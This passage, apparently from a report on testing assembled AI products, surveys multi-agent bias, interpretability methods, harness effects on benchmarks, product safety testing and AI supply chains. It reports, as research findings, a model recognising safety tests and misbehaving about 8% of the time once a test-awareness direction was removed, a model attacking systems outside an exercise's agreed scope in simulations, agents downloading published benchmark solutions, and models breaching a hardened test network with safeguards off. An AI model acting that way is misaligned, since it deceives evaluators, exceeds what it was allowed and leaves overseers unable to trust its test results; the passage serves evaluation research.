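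Groups of agents can develop a bias that none of their members has. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same word from two options, and repeated this until the whole group agreed. GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African". The smallest groups, of four sizes tested, settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs, and the largest did so in practically every run. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test with five agents would have given the wrong answer for six.

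The game is artificial, and the researchers simulated the larger groups from recorded probabilities instead of running the models. Critics of an earlier experiment with the same game argued that its results could come from the models' training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that bias appeared among agents that were unbiased on their own, and varied from model to model. This doesn't fully rule out an influence from training, but testing a single agent would have missed the bias whatever its origin.

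A group's behaviour can also depend on its history. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told an agent what the others in its group thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. They tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In most cases, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

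P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference. Take β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly split group, m is 0 and an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to 6%. The group then stays with an opinion that its members would not favour if they started evenly split. With a stronger preference, such as h = 0.4, it drifts back.

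"Misalignment" here means that a group departs from the opinion it would normally reach, which need not be harmful. This happens only when opinion in the group is unevenly split at the start, and not always then. Groups running on Gemma 3 27B returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels whatever the starting split. On another question, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group changed its view and kept the new one after the 35 had left. A tester who always started the group from an even split would not have seen this change.

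## Can a large model itself be divided into parts that can be tested?

So far the language model has counted as one component, although it is by far the largest in the shop's assistant and the hardest to specify. It contains billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If testers could find the parameters that make the model request a refund, they could test that part directly, much as they can test the £100 limit.

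Most language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a block called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the vector, so it is a running total. The MLP contains units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number, its activation.

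### Removing a neuron or a head

Neurons are hard to test as separate parts because one neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them almost perpendicular directions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Three directions 120 degrees apart also fit, but they interfere, because a vector of length 1 along one of them has a component of cos 120° = −0.5 along each of the others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions fit with only slight interference.

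If one neuron helps with both refunds and French grammar, disabling it affects both, so a tester can't treat it as the refund component. Fine-tuning blurs the boundaries further because it mixes several suppliers' contributions in the same parameters.

Other parts of a model may also compensate for a missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers and found that another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training and so can teach a model to cope with missing parts.

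*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads. A model gives every possible next token a score. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the right token's score, but replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.5. The rest of the model has then repaired the difference:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect = −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5

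An ablation test would measure only a quarter of this head's normal contribution. The study ran Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens and, for each head, examined the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, including some in the last layer, which have no further heads or MLPs after them. Other model families gave similar results. The repair was imperfect, so ablation still detects some of a head's effect, but it can understate the head's role.

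One remedy is to disable parts in groups, because a backup can't compensate if it is disabled too. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted text, did this with four, six or all eight of the heads in a layer. But testing every group soon becomes impractical, because even eight heads form 255 groups and large models have far more heads than that.

### Do "experts" have recognisable jobs?

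Many large models contain parts with a more promising name. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many small MLPs, the experts, instead of one large one. For each token, a small network called the router gives every expert a weight. The layer runs only the experts with the highest weights and adds their outputs in proportion:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is its weight, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Suppose the router gives four experts weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the layer runs the top two. Many designs rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, so the output is 0.625 E₁(x) + 0.375 E₂(x). If a tester disables expert 1, the router can choose expert 3 instead, and the output becomes 0.667 E₂(x) + 0.333 E₃(x). The test has then also added expert 3 and raised the weight of expert 2 from 0.375 to 0.667.

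Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. Some earlier studies linked them to broad subjects such as biology or coding, and others to particular tokens or grammatical patterns. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labelled hundreds of experts automatically and concluded that both views are incomplete, because experts often behave like specialists in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found clearer divisions by subject, with experts grouped into broad domains and specialising in subfields within them. Each expert dominated a set of features, about half of which no other expert dominated, and experts overlapped substantially almost only when their subfields were neighbours.

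*RouterInterp* (2026) points out that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Those topics could be related, but the paper's alternative hypothesis is that they are unrelated, in which case experts would have the same problem as neurons.

The router can also make neurons inside experts look more specialised than they are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined neurons in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons seemed unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead. Much of the apparent specialisation in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

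Even an accurate subject label wouldn't be enough for a safety test. An expert labelled "toxicology" might supply knowledge about poisons without affecting whether the model refuses to share it. If *RouterInterp*'s alternative is right, disabling that expert to remove the knowledge could also damage unrelated skills.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Since the model's own parts are hard to interpret, researchers have tried to extract better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train on activations recorded from one place in the model. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few features:

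fᵢ = max(0, x · eᵢ + cᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, eᵢ is the direction that detects it, cᵢ is a constant, and dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training favours reconstructions that are close to x and use few features. For the kettle message, the result might be 3 units of "damaged goods", 2 units of "wants money back" and a remainder that no feature captures. People or another model assign these labels based on the texts that activate each feature.

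To check faithfulness, researchers replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions get. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features at one layer of GPT-4 made the model predict text only as well as it did 10% of the way through training. This 10% is not the share of GPT-4's behavior that the features explain.

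An autoencoder shows which features are active at one place in the model, while circuit tracing is meant to show how features lead to an answer. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes a version of circuit tracing for GPT-2, a small and much older model. This version replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles an autoencoder but is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. Other transcoders replace parts of the attention heads and use about 10–20 features per token to determine which earlier tokens matter.

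The tracing itself uses a single prompt. The researcher calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then drops the weak connections. The result is a diagram in which, for example, "cracked" leads to "damaged goods" and then to a refund request. To check the diagram, the researcher tests whether the model with transcoders gives nearly the same answer as the original, and whether changing a feature in the original has the effect expected from the diagram.

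Even a correct diagram covers only the prompt it came from. Bushnaq and colleagues also object that transcoders compute differently from the network they replace, which makes it hard to predict how the real model will behave on other kinds of text. The share of behaviour that circuits explain is hard to compare with the GPT-4 figure, because researchers rarely report results in terms of training compute.

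Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. A tester can guard against such misleading explanations by running the same method on an untrained copy of the model. If the explanations look equally good, they are not evidence about what the trained model learned.

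### Splitting up the parameters

Parameter decomposition divides the model's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) showed that one version of the method could recover known mechanisms in toy models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

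Most of a model's parameters are in matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the incoming vector. The method writes each matrix W as a sum of very simple ones:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction in the input, v, and adds one direction, u, to the output. For every token, another network estimates each piece's importance, g, from 0 to 1. Training keeps these values as low as possible, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when each piece is multiplied by any number between its g and 1. This means a piece can be shrunk or removed if its g is 0 but must be left unchanged if its g is 1.

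This has to hold for every combination of pieces because one piece may be a backup for another. If either of two pieces can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing but removing both breaks the model, so the method has to count at least one as important. Nobody can try every combination, so the researchers tested random ones and had a program search for the most damaging ones. If the pieces passed completely, a tester could study them one at a time without worrying that the unimportant ones would matter in some other combination.

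The method found about 10,000 active pieces, and an average token needed 205 of them (2.1%). The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. Lower loss is better, and the last column shows when in training the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces in place | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
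| Important pieces, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with some importance for the token | 2.94 | 11.8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the typical probability the model gives the right next token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. Late in training, even small gains take a great deal of computing, so the last row is equivalent to losing 88% of the training. Stricter cut-offs for importance brought the figure down to 8%.

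The search for damaging combinations did much more harm. The researchers measured the difference between the two models' predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but they describe the decomposition as not at all robust at 160 steps. The pieces therefore can't yet be treated as independent components.

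The pieces still seem more useful than attention heads in some ways. Many of the pieces in attention layers had a recognisable function that was spread over several heads, so a tester who removed one head at a time could have missed it. The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. When each method was trained in its standard way, the pieces gave better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the training goals were the same, although the transcoders were less robust to being tested on a different goal from the one they were trained for.

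### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped discover the circuit that made superposition famous, and works at the company Goodfire, as do several of the researchers behind the parameter decomposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the car-and-cat neuron was detecting a V shape that cars and cats share. Cammarata's essay estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job.

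In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, which another model used to simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. That is a good result for single neurons, but it doesn't show that descriptions of all the neurons together would reproduce 73% of the model's behaviour.

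The reply from inneratom-ai applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a clear label, a tester would still have to find out which of their roughly 41 billion pairs interact.

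The disagreement may partly be about which part of the model matters. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running total that passes between layers, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons. The same model could then contain both readable neurons and heavily compressed vectors. *Media Monitor*, however, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

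### Turning an explanation into a proof

A good explanation of a model could, in principle, support a guarantee about its behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tried this with one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list. The method uses a model's parameters and an explanation of how the model works to prove a minimum accuracy for it.

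Without an explanation, a computer can get such a guarantee by trying every list. If a list has four places and each can hold any of 64 numbers, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. With eight places, there are about 281 trillion. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 50,277 possible tokens and takes up to 512 at a time, so the number of full-length inputs has more than 2,400 digits.

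Understanding how a model works can shorten the testing. Suppose, to simplify, that a model always gives more attention to the larger of two numbers and then copies the number with the most attention. A program can check the first claim on 64² = 4,096 pairs and the second on 64 numbers, instead of trying 17 million lists. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding produces shorter proofs. They also graded explanations by the accuracy each could guarantee, since an explanation that leaves out something important gives a weaker guarantee.

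A proof about the model can fail because of the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten leftover effects can each change an answer's score by 0.1 in either direction. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1.0. If the right answer leads by 0.8, the proof fails even though the model would almost always be right. Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle and suggested settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. That might make the method usable on larger models, but an estimate would not rule out the rare failures for which a proof is most valuable.

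### Testing with only a few understood parts

Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have shifted away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. That team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

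One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Tools that inspect activations could reveal some of what the text leaves out. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one such tool, the J++ lens, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Despite the change in priorities, Goodfire continues to work on decomposition, and so does Anthropic, whose June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

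The simplest tool of this sort is a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect one property from the model's activations. It might calculate

score = w · x + b

and report the property when the score is above zero. To build one, a tester collects activations from cases with and without the property and fits w and b to separate them. The tester can then count misses and false alarms on new cases, just as with the shop's input filter, without knowing what the model's other parts do.

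Researchers can show that a model's test results are too favourable by understanding one direction in its activations, without explaining the rest of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time, according to Nanda and colleagues. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it never suspected a test.

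Showing that the model is safe would take much more. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a major reason for studying models' insides was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. An explanation that works on ordinary text may leave out the parts of the model that become active in those situations. A probe has the same weakness because it can only learn from collected cases, so even one that detects every known case of deception could miss a different kind.

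Partial explanations are therefore much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. They can still help a shop choose a model, since a probe that detects when the model classifies its input as a likely test could keep the shop from trusting a misleadingly good score. But the developer would have to run the probe, because the shop rents its model and receives only text and tool requests, not activations.

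## How well does a test of the model predict the behaviour of the product?

The shop can't look inside the model it rents, but it can read the scores that the developer and outside testers publish. Those scores measure the model alone, or the model with software that the shop doesn't use. Singapore AISI warns that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail once a company adds its own data, filters and retriever. The shop therefore needs to know how well a published score predicts its assistant's performance.

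### Where the testing effort goes

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed how computer scientists measure whether AI lives up to ethical principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy. They searched two large collections of computing research, mainly for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, and kept 257 that proposed such measures. These papers proposed 791 measures in total, and the researchers recorded which part of an AI system each one was about.

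| Part of the system | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% |
| Output | 337 | 42.6% |
| Interaction between users and the output | 201 | 25.4% |
| Data or other input | 128 | 16.2% |
| Full system | about 22 | about 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can cover several parts. The last row is an estimate from the review's breakdown by type of harm, in which full-system measures make up 10.7% of one group of 205 measures. Most of these full-system measures concern sustainability, such as the total energy a system uses.

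The 3% figure probably understates how many measures cover a finished product. A measure of how a loan program's approvals differ between groups counts as an output measure, but it is also an end-to-end test if the approvals come from the assembled program. The review also counted published methods, not the tests companies run, and most of the papers are older than today's assistants and agents.

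Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a component measure to a harm that users suffered. One measure, for example, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A high share is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether anyone read those sentences or was harmed by them. The lack of traced cases doesn't mean that component scores fail to predict harm. A buyer would also struggle to use many of the scores, since only 26.9% of the measures came with a stated criterion for judging the result.

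Some newer safety tests for language models also leave out the rest of the product. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with another paper, gives three examples. SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. AIR-Bench 2024 tests models without any other components. HarmBench's developers recognised that filters matter but tested without them, probably because so many combinations of filters and settings are possible.

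### One model in several harnesses

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the harness (also called a scaffold) by running the same model on the same tasks and changing only the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) also kept constant the time limit and the amount of text the model could take in, since either could affect the score.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning up sales data. Programs checked the finished files and gave partial credit, up to 100 points per task. For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. The tenth was very different:

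| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

Large differences between models mostly held across harnesses, but small ones did not. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score in six of the seven harnesses, and its worst score was better than Gemma's best. In contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra was 2.2 points ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code and 2.4 points behind it in OpenCode.

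If models and harnesses had separate effects that simply added up, a tester could predict the score of any pair:

predicted score = model's average + harness's average − overall average

For GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, this gives 70.7 + 66.1 − 65.0 = 71.8, close to the actual 73.1. For Qwen in Goose, it gives 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3, about twice the actual 25.9, even though both averages include that low score. The difference is an interaction between Qwen and Goose. Yao and colleagues traced two kinds of failure in Qwen's runs, one in choosing tools and the other in resuming work after a corrected tool call. Anyone who knew only the averages would have had no warning of either failure.

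Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of the smaller gaps could be luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked for this by repeating runs with the same model and harness. They tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the harness typically changed the result for 13%, and so did repeating the run. On a set of 445 problems, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons.

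The exceptions were again specific pairs of model and harness. Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of the larger set in OpenCode, but 78.2% and 79.3% in the other two harnesses. Some of its replies reached a length limit, and OpenCode didn't let the model continue them. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode, scoring 14 points higher than in the weakest harness.

OpenCode was the worst harness for Qwen3.8-27B in Liu and Han's experiment but the best in Harness-Bench. Different settings may partly explain this, but the tasks also differed. Even a test that uses the product's own model and harness may poorly predict how the product behaves on another kind of work.

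Researchers disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points and changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.0. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports the opposite for three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in which tasks were solved, the harness 0.3%, and the task itself 32%. One model still lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one harness.

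Both results can be correct, because each depends on which models and harnesses the researchers picked. Comparing three similar models in three very different harnesses will make the harness look important. So the shop can't apply a fixed split between model and harness to its own assistant.

Public leaderboards suggest larger harness effects than most controlled experiments do, but they are weaker evidence. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), scores for the same model in different harnesses had a median range of 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 for repeat submissions of the same model and harness. However, the teams behind those entries may have put in very different amounts of work. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) puts the harness's apparent share of the variation in SWE-bench Verified scores at 38%, but cautions that most runs use a model and a harness that each appear only once in the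 data. The effects of the two can't be separated in those runs.

The experiment closest to the shop's case used a simulated retail customer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks in one harness and 6 in another. All three models did worst in the same harness, which suggests that the harness affects performance. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its result went from 11 tasks to 13, so 15 tasks are too few to measure the size of the effect.

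### What the other components do to safety

A harness mostly affects whether the model finishes its work. The system prompt, retrieved documents and further training can also affect whether it refuses harmful requests, and Goh and colleagues cite earlier research on each. An and colleagues (2025) showed that adding a retriever can make a language model less safe. Other researchers found that small changes to a system prompt, or to its length, can do the same. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless and widely used.

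For the shop, this means that a developer's safety score may describe the model before the shop weakened it. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 1% of a set of harmful requests when it runs alone. With the shop's prompt and documents, the figure is 4%, and the output filter misses a quarter of those replies. Customers then receive unsafe replies to

4% × 25% = 1%

of the requests. In this invented example the model's original score happens to be right for the whole assistant, but only because two changes cancel out. If the shop replaced the filter with one that misses half of the unsafe replies, the rate would double and the model's score would stay the same. The tester also has to measure the filter's miss rate on the replies that this model writes with these documents. A rate from the filter company's own examples may not apply.

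Goh and colleagues, most of whom work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested two complete applications, both chatbots that were about to open to the public. They used 1,600 basic prompts and another 33,600 made by putting the basic prompts into templates for common attacks, an average of 21 disguised versions of each. They looked only at what went in and what came out.

The two chatbots responded quite differently, which the team attributed to their configuration and context. The tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them before launch. The team would have needed ablation to find out how much of the difference came from the prompt, the documents or the filters.

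The right answer can also differ between products. Goh and colleagues would not test a biology tutor for giving medical advice, because biology lessons involve medical content. They also describe a refund chatbot whose owner, worried about liability, doesn't want it to respond to messages about self-harm. A kind and sensible reply would pass a general safety test but break the owner's rule. So a model's safety score may not apply to the product, even if the model behaves exactly the same way inside it.

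### A break-in under test conditions

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, which used a simulated company network with strong security controls, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a network account, and had to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the company's research systems.

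Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Twelve runs are a small sample, but they are enough to show that success was no accident. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The greater uncertainty is about what would happen under other conditions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, summarises the institute's long list of caveats. Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack through OpenAI's public product would be, and others probably made it harder:

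| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the model's chances |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | Better |
| Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the break-in | Better |
| A mistake in the router's settings let the model reach protected services from the start | Better |
| Some of Windows' security features were off | Better |
| No human expert helped the model | Worse |
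| The model had a limited budget, and a better harness might have helped it | Worse |
| The network had no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems | Probably worse |

Some of the test's conditions raise the success rate and others lower it, so subtracting a fixed percentage from "12 out of 12" won't give a figure for real companies. The result shows that these models can break into a well-protected network of this kind without human help. It is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the ordinary product, because the test left out the safeguards, which are components of that product.

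Another evaluation of one of the same models found weaker performance than someone who had read only about Zero Energy might have expected. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware, graded by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top grade, called "elite".

Tests of single skills can be misleading in the same way. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which test separate skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a network with much weaker defences than Zero Energy, it completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. A long attack requires the model to connect many steps across several computers, which the separate tasks don't test.

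### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. For example, suppose a model writes, "Your refund is on hold. Please confirm your bank details." This is ordinary service if the shop sends it to a customer whose payment has bounced, but fraud if a stranger sends it to the same customer. The text is identical in both cases, so no test of the model can classify it as safe or unsafe. Its safety depends on who can use the model to send messages, to whom, and what checks are in place.

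Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion about abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They want to compare AI with people across ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and they favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, so an outside tester may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if the tester could, the result would not represent the product people use.

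They acknowledge two drawbacks. A model will seem more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person would with a calculator. It also becomes harder to know what a test measures, since a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. Liu and Han had this problem in their programming experiment. In early runs with internet access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and removed internet access.

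These drawbacks matter more to a researcher than to the shop. The shop doesn't mind whether its assistant gives the descaling instructions from memory or looks them up, as long as they are right for the kettle. But it can't expect another company's results with the same model to apply to its own assistant, because the other company's tools affected those results.

Defenders of model tests usually argue that one model can end up in thousands of products, including many that don't exist yet. Nobody can test them all, but a test of the model might establish a limit on what any of them could do. This is one reason to switch off safeguards during a test. When UK AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack computers outside the agreed scope of an exercise, it turned off the model's classifiers, which are filters designed to block such activity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain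 attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the aim was to measure what the model attempts with no interventions. With the filters on, a tester could wrongly conclude that the model was well behaved when the filters had blocked its attacks.

The claim about limits is only half right, though. Let s(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. The most that anyone could achieve with the model is its score in the best possible harness, and the harness in the test is just one of the candidates. So

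s(m, tested harness) ≤ highest s(m, h) over all harnesses

A test result therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's potential, so a failure doesn't show that the potential is low. Someone who tested Qwen3.8-27B only in Goose would have recorded 25.9 points for a model that can reach at least 65.1. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into Zero Energy, but it might have succeeded with better tools or an expert's help. Jones and colleagues also found that people can misuse several models in combination, so even a perfect test of one model would not show the upper limit of what a product with two models could do.

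A product can be more or less safe than a test of the model's refusals suggests. Adding a retriever or training the model further can make the product less safe, and adding a filter can make it safer.

The case for testing the model is strongest when a developer plans to release its weights for anyone to download and run. Users can leave out every filter the developer recommends and train the model further until it stops refusing. There is no single finished product to test before the release, and the developer can't take back the copies afterwards. The developer therefore has to base the release decision on tests of the model, in which testers use the best harness they can build and try to remove the safety training themselves. A good refusal score would give little assurance of safety, because the people most likely to do harm would have the strongest reason to train the refusals away.

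A rented model is different because the developer keeps control of the filters and can withdraw access. Goh and colleagues stress that tests of applications should complement the model developers' safety tests, not replace them. The developer can find out what its model can do without safeguards, which the shop lacks the access and expertise to do. But the shop rents the model with safeguards, and only the shop can test it with its own prompt, documents and refund tool.

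## What can be tested when other firms supply the parts and can change them?

When the shop tests its assistant, it tests whatever versions its four suppliers are running that day. Those firms have suppliers of their own, and any firm in the network can change its part without asking the shop. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network as a directed graph. Each node is a component, such as a model or a dataset, and an edge from one node to another means the second depends on the first. A component's parents are the ones it depends on directly. Its ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on.

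Suppose the moderation company made the shop's input filter by fine-tuning a free public model on examples of abuse, and the AI developer built its language model from the same public model. The graph then has these edges:

- web text → public model
- public model → input filter
- abuse examples → input filter
- public model → language model
- input filter → shop's assistant
- language model → shop's assistant

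The shop has contracts for the last two edges and may not know that the others exist.

### What the shop can't separate, see or undo

Fine-tuning blends the suppliers' contributions so that they are hard to separate, which Hopkins and colleagues compare to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks. If the input filter misses threats written in slang, the public model may never have learned the slang, or the abuse examples may have taught the filter to ignore it. The finished filter could behave identically in both cases, so the shop can't identify the supplier at fault by testing it. The moderation company could, if it still had the original model for comparison.

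Other problems come from interactions that the shop can't see. In the paper's definition, a firm knows about ancestors up to m steps away, and interactions between more distant ones are hidden from it. The shop knows only its direct suppliers, so m is 1, but the shared public model is two steps away. If that model has a blind spot, the filter and the language model may both have inherited it and so miss the same attacks. The shop would then be wrong to multiply their miss rates, as it was with the two input filters.

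Control is also spread over several firms, so a supplier can make a change that nobody downstream can reverse. For example, the moderation company might replace its filter's score for each message with a plain "allow" or "block". The shop could then no longer choose its own threshold, and it couldn't recover the scores by changing its prompt or code. If one company owned both parts, its two teams could agree on a fix internally.

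Hopkins and colleagues add a fourth difficulty, feedback loops. If the shop publishes help pages written by the language model and the developer later trains on them, the shop's assistant has helped produce the model it runs on.

### Explanations that get worse along the way

To study how well information travels through a supply chain, Hopkins and colleagues imagined a hiring tool that relies on other firms' services to process applications. Its developer has to explain each decision, and does so with a set of slopes that measure how much a slight change in each fact about the applicant would change her score.

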